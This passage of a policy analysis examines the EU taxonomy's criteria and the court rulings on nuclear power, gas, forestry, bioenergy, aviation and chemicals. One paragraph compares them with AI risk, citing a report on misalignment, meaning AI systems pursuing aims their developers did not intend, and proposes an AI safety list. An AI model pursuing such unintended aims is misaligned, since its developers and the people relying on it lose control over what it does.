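On waste, the JRC endorsed deep geological disposal, burying the waste in stable rock behind several natural and engineered barriers. Once closed, the store should stay safe without anyone looking after it. To show this in advance, its designers model how radioactive material might escape over the whole period the store must stay safe, and compare the resulting dose to people with a legal limit far below natural background radiation. "Natural reactors", uranium deposits in which nuclear reactions once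 took place, provide some evidence of how such material behaves over very long periods. *Expert report suggests nuclear qualifies as green taxonomy investment*, an article on the Spanish industry site Foro Nuclear, reports that the JRC still acknowledged that "no long-term operational experience is presently available".

The JRC used two measures of harm from severe accidents. The first was the fatality rate, the average number of deaths per unit of electricity. Nuclear power's rate was similar to those of other ways of generating electricity, and the newest reactors had the lowest rate of all. But an activity that kills one person every year has the same rate as one that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years, so the JRC also estimated the largest number of deaths that a single accident could credibly cause. This number was high for nuclear power, though comparable with that for hydropower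 outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

The hydropower figure comes from actual dam failures, while the nuclear figure comes from a model of an accident expected about once every ten billion years per gigawatt of capacity. For 100 gigawatts of reactors, that means one such accident every 100 million years. No operating record could confirm a frequency that low, so its accuracy depends on whether the modellers thought of everything that could go wrong.

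The JRC did not assess the other effects of an accident, such as contaminated land and the relocation of whole communities, because nobody had assessed such effects for the other activities in the taxonomy. Article 19 requires equal treatment of activities, but in this case equal treatment excluded from the comparison the harms that most distinguish a nuclear accident from other industrial accidents.

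The JRC accepted that mining, power generation, reprocessing and waste storage can all cause significant radiological harm. It concluded that complying with suitable criteria would reduce the harm to an acceptable level, and drafted some example criteria. Most of these required operators to follow EU nuclear law and standards that European regulators had already agreed.

Opponents of nuclear power were not persuaded. *Sustainability at risk* (2021), a critique from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, disputes the JRC's assumptions about waste and accident risk. It also covers proliferation, the risk that civilian nuclear technology helps a country obtain nuclear weapons.

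### Two expert reviews

The Commission asked two expert bodies, the Article 31 group and the Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER), to review the report within three months. The Article 31 group advises on radiation protection under Euratom, the EU's nuclear treaty, while SCHEER has a wider environmental remit. They finished within a day of each other in June 2021 and came to rather different views.

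The Article 31 Group of Experts endorsed the JRC's main findings by 28 votes to one, with three abstentions. It agreed that deep disposal is appropriate and safe on present knowledge, and thought gaps in the science were unlikely to change the assessment much. It also thought the JRC's worst-case death toll was too high, because the JRC had assumed a dense population around the plant and no protective measures outside it, and had used a model that probably overstates the effect of low doses.

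The group conceded that nobody can show by observation how a store will perform over thousands of years, so it relied on licensing instead. A regulator will license a store only if the operator makes a convincing case that the effect on people will stay low. More generally, the group concluded that a nuclear activity in the EU automatically satisfies the requirements on radiation if it can get a licence.

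Claudia Engelhardt, the German member who voted against, objected to this step. She argued that a country can reasonably accept a small remaining risk in return for electricity, but that doing so does not make the technology sustainable. She also rejected the JRC's reason for leaving out the wider effects of accidents. No other technology in the taxonomy needs comparable layers of physical barriers and emergency planning, so in her view assessors should not treat nuclear power like the rest.

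SCHEER (2021) found the JRC's work on non-radioactive effects mostly comprehensive, but objected to its comparisons with other technologies. Doing less harm than another listed technology is "different to" doing no significant harm, because the other technology may itself do a good deal of harm. This is a fair reading of the regulation, which has no general rule that an activity passes if a listed activity does more harm. The JRC's method is more useful for checking that the Commission treats activities consistently.

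The committee similarly objected to the reliance on regulation. A legal limit prevents harm only if someone enforces it, and much of the harm from nuclear power happens where EU law does not apply. By the JRC's own figures, uranium mining accounts for about 91% of the life cycle's water pollution and nearly all of its toxicity to people and ecosystems. About 90% of the uranium the EU needs comes from seven countries outside Europe.

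SCHEER wanted the JRC's assessment of accidents to consider measures other than deaths, and the possibility that several reactors on one site fail together. It pointed out that many past incidents came from human failures or from underestimated hazards, such as earthquakes and tsunamis. Such events can make a very low calculated probability wrong.

SCHEER had no specialists in high-level waste, the subject that had stopped the expert group in 2020, and no time to recruit any. A full opinion would have taken six months, but the Commission wanted the work by the end of June, so they agreed on a more limited review. SCHEER still noted that the findings on waste relied on models that had not been externally validated, and it judged the uncertainty moderate to high. The Commission therefore had strong support on waste from the radiation experts, but no full review from SCHEER, which had the broader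 environmental expertise.

### The conditions adopted in 2022

The Complementary Climate Delegated Act covers three nuclear activities: advanced reactors that have not reached the market and produce little waste, new plants that use the best available technology, and existing plants. A new plant needs its construction permit by 2045. An existing plant needs authorisation from regulators by 2040 for the work that extends its life.

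For a new plant, the main conditions are:

- The country has funds to pay for managing the waste and dismantling the plant.
- It already has working disposal sites for very low-, low- and intermediate-level waste.
- It has a documented plan, with detailed steps, for a high-level waste site that will operate by 2050.
- From 2025, the plant uses accident-tolerant fuel, which can withstand a loss of cooling for longer than ordinary fuel. The national safety regulator must have approved the technology.
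- Its life-cycle emissions are below 100 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Several of these conditions apply to the country rather than the company, so two identical reactors can have different statuses if only one of their governments has planned for the waste. This is sensible, since a company cannot create a national waste site alone, but it also means the company's label depends on promises by future governments.

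The Commission addressed the doubt about high-level waste with the plan for 2050, which is stricter than a general statement of intent. But a company can still report a reactor as aligned long before the country has a permanent store for the spent fuel. Finland was furthest ahead in 2021, when its regulator had accepted the documentation for a planned store.

### Austria's lawsuit and the standard of review

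Austria, a long-standing opponent of nuclear power, asked the EU's General Court to annul the act in October 2022. The Official Journal of the European Union (2023) lists 16 legal grounds for the challenge, eight on nuclear power and eight on gas. Luxembourg supported Austria, and nine countries, including France, Poland and Finland, supported the Commission. The court dismissed the whole case on 10 September 2025.

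The outcome depended heavily on how closely the court was willing to examine the Commission's reasoning. The standard it applied appears in Tribunal de l’UE's *Autriche c. Commission* (2025), the judgment in French:

- On questions of law, such as the meaning of "transitional", the court decides for itself.
- On procedure, it checks that the Commission examined all the relevant facts carefully and impartially.
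- On complex scientific and technical assessments, it looks only for a manifest error. The evidence must be accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, but the court does not replace the Commission's judgement with its own.

To prove a manifest error, a claimant has to bring enough evidence to make the Commission's assessment implausible. The court held that criticism in the scientific literature cannot, by itself, call an analysis into question.

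### Procedure, powers and the need for nuclear power

Austria complained that the Commission had not properly consulted governments and the public. The EU General Court disagreed, citing the expert bodies, the impact assessment and the public consultations at various stages, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU General Court upholds Commission’s classification of nuclear energy and natural gas*.

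Austria also argued that a question as controversial as nuclear power belongs to Parliament and the Council, because the EU treaties bar legislators from delegating the "essential elements" of a law. The court found that the taxonomy's essential elements are its objectives, the general conditions for sustainability and the requirements for the criteria, but not the choice of individual activities. The legislators had ruled out power from solid fossil fuels and could have ruled out nuclear power too. The court added that a question can be controversial without being essential in the treaty's sense.

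Austria also argued that nuclear power cannot be a transitional activity, because the category is meant for high-emission industries that have to improve and nuclear power is already low-carbon. The court found no such limit in the regulation. It also accepted the Commission's view that no low-carbon alternative exists at a sufficient scale to meet demand continuously and reliably. The Platform on Sustainable Finance had objected to the same phrase in the draft gas criteria. The court held that an alternative is not feasible if it cannot meet demand reliably, and that the Commission has to take security of supply into account.

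Austria next argued that a plant with a permit issued in 2045 may open too late to help the EU reach climate neutrality by 2050. The Platform had made the same point, and the arithmetic is sound because reactors take many years to build. The court answered that Austria had quoted the Platform without adding evidence of its own. It also held that a measure is not unlawful merely because it may not work, which greatly limits what a court can do about a weak criterion.

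The court supported its reasoning with the text governments agreed at the 2023 UN climate conference, which names nuclear power among the low-emission technologies to speed up. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2022, so it could not have relied on that text.

Finally, Austria argued that nuclear plants would tie up money and slow the growth of renewables for decades. As Linklaters explains, the regulation forbids activities from locking in "carbon-intensive" assets, and a reactor is not carbon-intensive, however long it lasts. On renewables, the court deferred to research the Commission had used.

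### How much harm the Commission had to consider

Article 19 requires both conclusive scientific evidence and precaution. Austria thought that precaution called for a higher level of protection than ordinary nuclear law provides, since the taxonomy is supposed to identify sustainable activities and not merely legal ones. The Tribunal de l’UE replied that the precautionary principle does not set any particular level of protection. It is a method for acting when the science is uncertain, and it has three steps:

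1. The authority identifies the possible harm.
2. Scientists assess the risk.
3. If the risk is higher than society should accept, the authority takes protective measures.

Scientists carry out the second step, but political institutions decide how much risk is acceptable. They must aim for a high level of protection, though not the highest technically possible, and they may not aim for zero risk. A research note for the German parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* (2025), explains that the Commission therefore did not have to prove that nuclear power posed no risk, because zero risk does not exist in practice.

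This makes the harm test usable, because hardly any activity would pass if any possibility of harm were enough to fail it. But the court did not set a threshold. It left the Commission to decide how small the probability of harm must be and how to weigh it against the size of the harm.

The court also allowed the Commission to rely on existing law. A recital to the regulation encourages it to base the harm criteria on existing minimum requirements. The Commission may go further but does not have to, and Austria itself admitted that the Commission had added some criteria. The legal argument is convincing, but the practical result is less satisfying because every reactor in the EU must comply with nuclear safety law anyway. A criterion that only repeats that law separates lawful plants from unlawful ones but does not help an investor identify which lawful plants are green.

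*Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the further holding that the Commission had taken sufficient account of normal operation, serious accidents and high-level waste. The Commission did not have to consider the mining and processing of uranium, because these are separate activities upstream of the power plant. It also did not have to consider armed conflict, sabotage or proliferation, which it had not considered for other kinds of power generation either.

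The court's ruling on uranium is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a life-cycle test. Mining causes nearly all of the toxic effects that the JRC found over the life cycle, so leaving it out removes most of that harm from the assessment. The treatment of mining is also inconsistent. Its carbon counts towards the 100-gram limit on life-cycle emissions, which is used to judge a plant's contribution to the climate, but the Commission may ignore water pollution from the same mine when it writes the harm criteria. In the court's defence, an assessor has to stop somewhere, and the court applied the same rule to methane leaks from gas production.

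Austria's last argument was that drought and other climate hazards could damage nuclear plants or force them to shut down. The court found this too speculative. That standard is hard to meet when a claim depends on a rare future event, because the evidence needed often appears only after the event has happened.

The court found only that the Commission could reasonably consider nuclear power green, not that it is green. Under the same standard, the court might well have upheld a decision to demand more protection than nuclear law does, or perhaps even to keep nuclear power off the list for lack of evidence about waste. Whoever drafts the criteria therefore has most of the power, and someone who thinks the drafter chose the wrong level of risk will rarely be able to correct it in court.

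### Reactions and the appeal

Linklaters wrote that the judgment removed the legal uncertainty for companies "for now", and that nuclear projects that meet the criteria may find it easier to get sustainable finance. In her State of the Union address that year, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU needed more homegrown renewables "with nuclear as a baseload", meaning a steady, round-the-clock supply.

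The European Renewable Energies Federation (EREF), an industry group, called the judgment a "serious blow" to the credibility of the EU's sustainable finance rules. EREF's *EU Court ruling on Taxonomy sets dangerous precedent for sustainable finance* (2025) also criticises how much discretion the court gave the Commission. That criticism would apply to the next activity considered for the taxonomy as much as to nuclear power. Atomstopp's *Appeal to urge against the dismissal of the lawsuit* (2025) is an October letter from anti-nuclear groups to the Austrian and Luxembourg environment ministers about the dismissal.

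Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable* reports that Austria's government then decided to appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Norbert Totschnig, the environment minister, called classifying nuclear power as sustainable a "misguided path". Austria argues that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission broke important procedural rules, and that the act settles fundamental questions reserved for legislators. It also alleges breaches of the taxonomy regulation itself.

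The deadline to appeal was two months and ten days after the court notified Austria of the judgment, or about 20 November 2025 if it did so on the day of the judgment. The ministry announced a decision to appeal, which suggests but does not prove that it filed one, and the current stage of the case is unclear. An appeal can raise only points of law, so the Court of Justice would not reconsider the evidence on waste or accidents. The argument about the standard of review matters most for future disputes, because a stricter standard would give claimants a better chance against any of the Commission's criteria. The nuclear criteria remain in force in the meantime.

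The most severe harms from AI are also rare, disputed and hard to find evidence for. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a report on three catastrophic risks: misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend), automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic worked out its model of misalignment more formally than the other two, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Even a formal model has the same weakness as the JRC's accident figure, because nobody can check it against a record of past catastrophes. Little work on the most capable models could pass an AI safety list that required proof of no significant harm, but a test that required only compliance with existing law would add little. Legislators should therefore state in the law which harms count,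 who assesses them and how much remaining risk is acceptable, because courts may leave those choices to whoever drafts the criteria.

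## Forestry and aircraft: criteria that existing practice already meets

For much of the harm test, the nuclear criteria relied on laws that reactors already have to follow. The test of substantial contribution can have the same weakness. If most of an industry already meets the criteria, the label gives companies little reason to change.

In its impact assessment of June 2021, the European Commission reasoned that treating compliance with EU law as a substantial contribution would label whole sectors sustainable without encouraging them to improve. It gave new buildings as an example of a better approach. EU law already required them to be "nearly zero-energy", so the November 2020 draft set the threshold at energy performance at least 20% better than that standard, a margin the final act reduced to 10%.

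The Commission also wanted criteria that the best companies could already meet with methods on the market. Each threshold therefore had to lie between the legal minimum and the best companies' current performance. Critics argued that the Commission had set the forestry and aircraft thresholds near the bottom of that range.

### Forest management in three versions

Forests take roughly 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air each year, but felling can release it again, so the Commission could not admit every forest to the taxonomy. It also found no usable numerical limit, because nobody has a practical way to measure how management changes the carbon in one stand of trees over decades, and a single figure would favour owners whose land suits fast growth.

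The Technical Expert Group built its March 2020 criteria around the practices of sustainable forest management. The Commission dropped that approach in its November 2020 draft, because it saw no fully agreed and verifiable reference point for such practices and the EU was still preparing a forest strategy. It asked forest owners for these things instead:

- A regularly updated management plan, with verification.
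- A "climate benefit analysis", which compares the forest's expected carbon balance with a baseline.
- Assurance that the benefit will last.

The European Commission presented the change as a gain in clarity, and the analysis is more precise than an instruction to manage a forest well. The plan is a weaker requirement. The Commission acknowledged that many owners already needed one under national law and that a national authority's ordinary approval could serve as verification, so an owner in such a country could meet this part of the criteria without doing anything new.

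The 2021 act kept both the plan and the analysis, but exempted holdings under 13 hectares from the analysis to spare small owners the paperwork. The plan became their main evidence of a substantial contribution.

Owners of larger holdings have to compare their forest with "business as usual", meaning how they would otherwise have managed it. This comparison rewards improvement rather than good performance. Suppose a forest absorbs 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the owner's usual felling would cut that to an average of 60. If the owner fells slightly less and the average is 65, the forest beats the baseline even though it absorbs 35% less than before. An owner who has managed a forest well for decades has a demanding baseline and may struggle to show any gain.

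### Wood as fuel

For bioenergy, which includes burning wood for heat and electricity, the expert group wanted greenhouse gas savings of at least 80% compared with fossil fuel, rising to 100% by 2050. It also limited the fuel to "advanced" feedstocks, mostly wastes and residues, from a list in EU renewable energy law. The Commission kept the 80% threshold but dropped the timetable for raising it and allowed a wider range of biomass. Its November 2020 draft classed bioenergy as a transitional activity, which would have meant regular reviews of the criteria, but the Commission removed that classification from the 2021 act.

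The taxonomy's requirement of an 80% saving was at most five years ahead of EU renewable energy law. The law already required 70% from new biomass power and heating plants, and was due to require 80% from plants opening from 2026.

The calculation also counts the carbon dioxide from burning biomass as zero, on the grounds that the plants absorbed it while they grew. This is false counting, as GlobalCapital argued in *Taxonomy in trouble*, a commentary on the November draft. Land used for fuel crops usually had plants growing on it before, so most of the absorption would have happened anyway. The objection is strong for crops and whole trees that would otherwise have kept growing, but weaker for waste that would have rotted. The expert group was trying to draw roughly this distinction in its list.

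### The Finnish and Swedish campaign

Forests cover about three-quarters of Finland and more than two-thirds of Sweden, and families own many of them. Both governments campaigned against the draft alongside their forest industries. They argued that national law already ensured sustainable forestry, for example by requiring owners to regenerate the forest after felling. They also argued that forest policy belongs mainly to the member states, and feared that a financial label would indirectly introduce common forestry rules.

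The campaign's complaint about paperwork was reasonable, but it is a better argument for simpler evidence than for a green label. A forest owner shouldn't have to prove from scratch what a national inspector has already checked, and Article 19 requires criteria that are easy to use. But if the law already requires sustainable forestry, an owner who obeys it is doing what every other owner has to do. By the Commission's own reasoning about EU law, that is not enough for a substantial contribution.

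Lighter criteria have not attracted many forest owners. The Confederation of European Forest Owners (CEPF, 2026) told the Commission in April that the sector was making very limited use of the taxonomy, because any extra income was unlikely to cover the costs of monitoring, reporting and verification. Proving compliance can evidently be expensive even when the criteria are close to existing practice. The European Commission's latest draft revision, *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), moves a little further towards national rules. For planting new forests, it would define a forest by national law wherever a national definition exists.

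### Campaign groups leave the Platform

In April 2021, as the Commission was about to present the final criteria, five organisations suspended their work in the Platform on Sustainable Finance to protest against the treatment of forestry and bioenergy: WWF, BirdLife, Transport & Environment, the environmental standards group ECOS and the consumer organisation BEUC. They left for good in September 2022, two months after Parliament let the gas and nuclear act stand, and accused the Commission of political interference in work that was supposed to be based on science.

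The walkout drew attention to the dispute, but it also removed some of the most persistent critics from the stage where outsiders have the most influence over the criteria. Academics and public bodies remained on the Platform alongside industry.

The earlier expert group showed how much such bodies depend on outside knowledge. GlobalCapital noted that most of the group's members were specialists in sustainable finance, and that some 200 other experts advised them on subjects such as chemicals and farm emissions. It called the group "a college of amateurs", which is unkind but fair, since nobody is an expert on forests, cement and aircraft at once.

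### What the court decided on bioenergy, wind and forests

An environmental group cannot usually challenge a delegated act directly. It first asks the Commission to review the act. If the Commission refuses, the group can ask the General Court to annul the refusal. ClientEarth used this route against the criteria for bioenergy and for the manufacture of plastics and organic base chemicals. The court dismissed its case on 10 September 2025, the same day it rejected Austria's challenge on nuclear power and gas.

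ClientEarth had questioned the science behind the criteria and their treatment of the full life cycle. Linklaters reports that the court found no evidence that the Commission had relied on unreliable science or ignored relevant findings, and held that the Commission could build on existing EU law on renewable energy and on carbon in land and forests. Brick Court Chambers' *General Court concludes that burning wooden biomass and manufacturing virgin plastic feedstock* (2025), a note from the chambers of ClientEarth's barrister, adds that "conclusive scientific evidence" in the regulation is a lower threshold than the words might suggest, and that the Commission may leave out a product's later uses if they are difficult to model.

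The reliance on existing law matters most here. The Commission's impact assessment had given a good reason not to equate legal compliance with a substantial contribution, but this was a policy preference, and the court asked only whether the regulation forbade equating them. The Commission had also added some of its own requirements to the bioenergy criteria, so it had not simply copied the law.

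In a separate judgment that day, the court upheld the criteria for wind power. Several environmental groups had objected that wind farms face no carbon dioxide threshold and that the criteria are descriptive rather than numerical. They also argued that the Commission had paid too little attention to the variability of wind and to possible harm to other environmental objectives. The court found that the Commission had acted within its discretion on all these points.

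A criterion that everyone meets can still be accurate. Practically every existing wind farm makes a substantial contribution under these criteria, and wind power is known to be far below the 100-gram limit. Many existing forests might also qualify, but whether usual forestry practice is good enough is disputed.

A third case, on forest management and forest bioenergy, ended in March 2026. Robin Wood and six other organisations argued that the Commission had treated having a management plan as making a substantial contribution. According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), they also complained that the criteria did not require owners to maintain a forest's capacity to absorb carbon, let alone increase it. The Commission had replied that its overarching aim was a verified plan.

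The court dismissed the case, finding that the Commission was not at fault for declining to align the criteria with the Paris Agreement beyond what EU law requires (Reuters, *Court upholds EU Commission green finance label for bioenergy*, 2026). Bioenergy Insight expects the bioenergy rulings to be appealed to the Court of Justice (*EU court upholds green finance label for biomass energy investments*).

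### The 2023 criteria for airliners

The Commission added aviation to the taxonomy in June 2023. The EU aviation safety agency's page *EU Taxonomy for Sustainable Activities* describes aviation as a transitional sector, meaning that it is particularly hard to decarbonise in the short term but can still become more efficient. An aircraft with no direct carbon dioxide emissions qualifies without further conditions on its climate contribution. The criteria for conventional airliners combine an efficiency margin, a limit based on replacement, and a condition on fuel.

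The efficiency margin is measured against a standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that limits the carbon dioxide emissions of newly designed aircraft according to their weight. Aircraft of more than 150 tonnes must be at least 1.5% below the limit, and those between 60 and 150 tonnes, the class that includes most short-haul jets, at least 2% below. Smaller aircraft must be at least 11% below.

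The replacement rule is meant to avoid rewarding growth in the world fleet. A manufacturer divides the number of aircraft permanently withdrawn from use worldwide over the previous ten years by the number delivered. If airlines withdrew four for every ten they received, the manufacturer can count only 40% of its qualifying aircraft as aligned.

From 2028, a new airliner must also be certified to fly entirely on sustainable aviation fuel, which producers make from materials such as waste oils or from captured carbon and hydrogen. The option for conventional airliners ends after 2032. Airlines have separate criteria, under which 15% of fuel must be sustainable in 2030, rising by two percentage points a year.

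Transport & Environment estimated that more than 90% of Airbus's order book would qualify. Airbus designed these aircraft well before the criteria existed, and the best seller, the A320neo, entered service in 2016. The estimate is a good guide to how many aircraft meet the efficiency margin, but a poorer one to what share of its revenue Airbus can report as aligned, because the replacement rule reduces that share.

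The replacement rule gives manufacturers credit when airlines retire old aircraft, including those they would have retired without the label because maintenance and fuel had become too expensive. Manufacturers can also meet the fuel condition easily, since an aircraft certified for sustainable fuel can still run on kerosene for its whole service life. The condition for airlines is stronger. EU law requires fuel suppliers to reach only 6% sustainable fuel in 2030, so an airline that wants to report aligned flights that year has to go well beyond the legal requirement.

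The industry argues, correctly, that nobody sells a zero-emission airliner and that a new aircraft burns less fuel than the one it replaces. The lack of a zero-emission alternative is close to the legal definition of a transitional activity, but such an activity must also match the best performance in its sector. A new Airbus is among the best aircraft now flying, some of which are models from the 1990s, but it is the normal choice among the aircraft an airline can order. The industry's case depends on comparing new aircraft with the existing fleet. Comparing them with other aircraft on sale is more useful if the aim is to get manufacturers to build something better than they already planned.

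### Two legal challenges, from opposite sides

Three environmental groups, Dryade, Fossielvrij NL and Protect Our Winters Austria, sued the Commission in the General Court in August 2024 after it refused to review the criteria. They contest the inclusion of certain conventional aircraft and of ships powered by liquefied natural gas, according to *Legal Challenge to the EU Taxonomy for Sustainable Activities*, a page from Francis Taylor Building, the chambers of one of their barristers. On shipping, they argue that the Commission had no conclusive evidence that its efficiency criterion makes a substantial contribution, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Dryade VZW and Others v. European Commission* (2024), which lists the case as pending. The court issued a background report in February 2026, MLex reported in *Court issues report in challenge to EU green investment rules* (2026).

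Dassault Aviation, a French maker of business jets, has meanwhile won a case against the same act. The 2023 criteria excluded aircraft built for private or commercial business aviation, and the court annulled that exclusion on 24 June 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU green taxonomy* (2026) explains that the Commission had justified the exclusion by comparing emissions per passenger kilometre with those of other transport. The court objected that this measure does not appear in the regulation and concerns flying an aircraft rather than making one. It added that the Commission could not assume that other transport was a low-carbon alternative, given differences in speed, flexibility and connections. It also found that the Commission had failed to consider that business jets can use sustainable fuel.

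Accounts differ on how much of the act the court annulled. The court's press release mentions only the exclusion. EBAA (2026), the business aviation association, which intervened on Dassault's side, reports that the court annulled the whole section on aircraft manufacturing. So does Bredin Prat's *Green Taxonomy* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented another company in the case. If they are right, the court also annulled the criteria for making airliners, and the Commission has to replace them.

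So far, challengers who wanted stricter criteria have lost, while a company that wanted its activity included has won. One successful case is too few to show a bias, but it does show that the court's deference has limits and that the Commission cannot exclude an activity by applying a measure that the law doesn't contain. The exclusion of business jets was probably the most popular part of the aviation criteria, but it had the weakest legal reasoning.

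### Additionality, with numbers

A benefit is additional only if it pays for work that would not have happened otherwise. A subsidy for planting trees has no additional effect if the owner had already ordered the seedlings, even if the trees do a lot of good.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and a government pays €100,000 a year to each one that meets a standard. The government can set the standard near current practice, so that 90 companies already meet it, or near the level of the leaders, so that only ten do. Assume the payment persuades five more companies to meet the lower standard, or ten more to meet the higher one.

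| | Lower standard | Higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that already comply | 90 | 10 |
| Companies that change because of the payment | 5 | 10 |
| Total cost per year | €9.5 million | €2 million |
| Cost per company that changes | €1.9 million | €200,000 |

Under the lower standard, almost 95% of the money goes to companies that do nothing differently, so each real change costs the government 19 times the advertised payment.

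A higher standard is also harder to reach, so fewer companies may change to meet it than the table assumes. If only one did, that change would cost €1.1 million, still less than a change under the lower standard, but the government would have changed one company instead of five. The best threshold therefore depends on how many companies are close enough to reach it, and a government can't judge that without knowing what the industry does now.

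The efficiency margin for airliners would be a poor basis for a subsidy, because most of the money would go to aircraft that Airbus had already designed and airlines had already ordered.

One remedy is to pay only for what exceeds a baseline. The climate benefit analysis tries to do this for forests, and an American proposal for an AI safety credit would do it for spending. But nobody can observe what a company would have done without the payment. The company knows its own plans best, and it has a financial reason to understate them.

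The companies that would claim under an AI safety list also have much of the expertise needed to write it. The largest AI developers run many of the tests the list would describe, on models that outsiders can examine only with their permission. Drafters would need their advice, but a developer that helps write a criterion for safety testing will naturally start from the tests it already runs. The drafters should therefore find out and publish how many likely claimants already meet each proposed criterion before they set the threshold. They should also include experts who have access to the models but would not claim the credit.

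## The chemicals test and the simplification of 2025 and 2026

Forest owners found it expensive to prove that they met criteria close to their existing practice. Makers of solar panels, batteries and heat pumps had even more difficulty proving compliance. Few people doubt that their products help to cut emissions, but the "do no significant harm" (DNSH) test also required them to account for hazardous chemicals in their products and factories, and many reported that they could not. Since a single failed criterion rules out alignment, a product could be denied the green label because paperwork for a component was missing.

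The requirements on chemicals are in Appendix C, one of the taxonomy's sets of common criteria. The Commission shortened the appendix in July 2025. In March 2026 it proposed rewriting the appendix as part of the wider revision that it adopted on 26 November 2026.

### What a manufacturer had to prove

Appendix C is a list of prohibitions with exceptions. The July 2025 version is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2025). Under it, an activity must not lead to the manufacture, sale or use of:

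- Persistent organic pollutants, which break down very slowly in nature, except as unintentional traces.
- Mercury, its compounds and products that contain it.
- Substances that damage the ozone layer, with some exceptions.
- Substances that EU law restricts in electrical equipment, such as lead and cadmium, except in the uses that the law exempts.
- Substances that REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, restricts, unless the company meets the conditions of the restriction.
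- Substances of very high concern in a concentration above 0.1% by weight, unless the company documents that no suitable alternative is on the market and that it uses them under controlled conditions.

Most of these prohibitions follow laws that manufacturers in the EU have to obey anyway. The rule on substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or harm reproduction, goes further. The European Chemicals Agency keeps a "candidate list" of about 250 of these substances. Companies may still use many of them, but to be aligned with the taxonomy, a company also has to show that no alternative would work.

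The solder in many solar panels contains lead, which is on the candidate list. Lead-free solder is also available, so a panel maker that uses lead has to argue that the alternative is unsuitable, perhaps because the joints would fail sooner. A battery maker faces a similar problem with NMP, a listed solvent that many factories use to coat electrodes. Very little NMP remains in the finished battery, but Appendix C covers the use of a substance as well as its presence in a product.

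Before July 2025, an additional paragraph extended the check to substances that met the same hazard criteria but were not on the candidate list. Many of these had only a "self-classification", meaning the companies selling them had judged the hazard themselves. The agency's database contained about 10,000 substances that met the criteria, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2025), which removed the paragraph.

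A manufacturer could not easily find out whether its components contained any of the 10,000 substances. EU law requires suppliers to tell business customers when a component contains more than 0.1% of a candidate-list substance, but has no such rule for the others. The manufacturer therefore had to ask its suppliers, who had to ask theirs. Some of these suppliers were outside the EU and had no reason to keep the records.

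Long supply chains make this kind of proof hard to complete. Suppose a battery maker needs declarations from 200 suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 99% chance of sending a usable one. The chance of a complete set is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. A missing declaration does not show that a component is harmful, and the maker can chase it or change suppliers.

### How often the test was the reason for failure

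The European Commission reported that companies often named the difficulty of proving DNSH as the main reason their activities were not aligned. It singled out Appendix C and gave solar panels, batteries and heat pumps as examples of products affected. The Commission added in its later draft revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2026), that companies unable to prove every criterion had reported significantly less aligned activity, even after taking real steps to comply.

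The Commission did not state in either document what a typical DNSH check costs or what share of eligible activities fail because of one. Its evidence is mostly what companies told it, and companies have an incentive to blame the paperwork rather than their products. The Commission had some doubts about this evidence too, noting that many participants in its 2025 consultations struggled to turn their complaints into precise proposals, and that the support for them was uneven.

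Judging by the available figures, many companies could pass the test. For 2023, manufacturing had the highest share of aligned turnover of any sector, at 36%, ahead of electricity supply at 33%. Sustainability Online reports that the average share of investment going to aligned activities rose from 24.43% in 2023 to 28.58% in 2025.

These averages do not show why the remaining activities failed. A solar company would report that its panels are not aligned if it complied but could not prove it, if it did not know what was in its components, or if it used lead where a good alternative existed. A company in the first situation has a fair complaint about the test, but the test is meant to exclude panels like those in the third.

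The complaint about the 10,000 substances is still credible, because suppliers understandably could not answer the question. Some of the test's defenders also wanted to narrow it.

### The first repair, July 2025

The Commission published a draft in February 2025 and received 331 responses in four weeks. It proposed either deleting the additional paragraph or limiting it to substances with a "harmonised classification", an official EU decision about a substance's hazards following an assessment by the European Chemicals Agency.

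Most companies and business associations wanted to delete the paragraph. Environmental groups and academics either preferred the limit or opposed any change. The Platform on Sustainable Finance supported the limit. Member states were divided, and the Commission deleted the paragraph.

The limit would have removed much of the uncertainty, because manufacturers can look up an official classification instead of comparing different suppliers' judgements. It would not have solved the whole problem, since suppliers would still have had to disclose what was in their components. The Commission chose the cheaper solution, but unless another law restricts the substance, a company can now leave out of its check a substance that its own producer considers carcinogenic. The company can do this until 18 months after the authorities add the substance to the candidate list.

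The same act clarified the exceptions for electrical equipment and ozone-depleting substances, and simplified what companies have to report. It became Delegated Regulation 2026/73 and applied to reports on the 2025 financial year, though companies could use the old rules for one more year, according to Linklaters (2026).

### The drafts of 17 March 2026

The Commission described the July act as urgent relief before a full review. Between September and December 2025, it held eleven "reality check" meetings on subjects from forestry to pharmaceuticals, and a call for evidence in November drew 431 submissions. On 17 March 2026, the Commission published two drafts, one for the climate criteria and one for the other four environmental objectives.

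The table compares three provisions in force with the text proposed in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2026). The draft could still change before adoption.

| Subject | Rules in force | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Substances of very high concern | The company documents that no suitable alternative is on the market and that it uses the substance under controlled conditions. | The company documents that it uses the substance under the controlled conditions required by EU chemicals law. When designing products, it also looks for practicable ways to avoid or reduce such substances, in proportion to its size and complexity. |
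| Mercury | No exceptions. | Exceptions in the EU's mercury law apply. |
| Proof that an activity does not harm water | An environmental impact assessment that covers water counts as proof. | If the law does not require an impact assessment, a valid permit counts. If there is no permit, the company can use other evidence, such as registering with the authorities or notifying them. |

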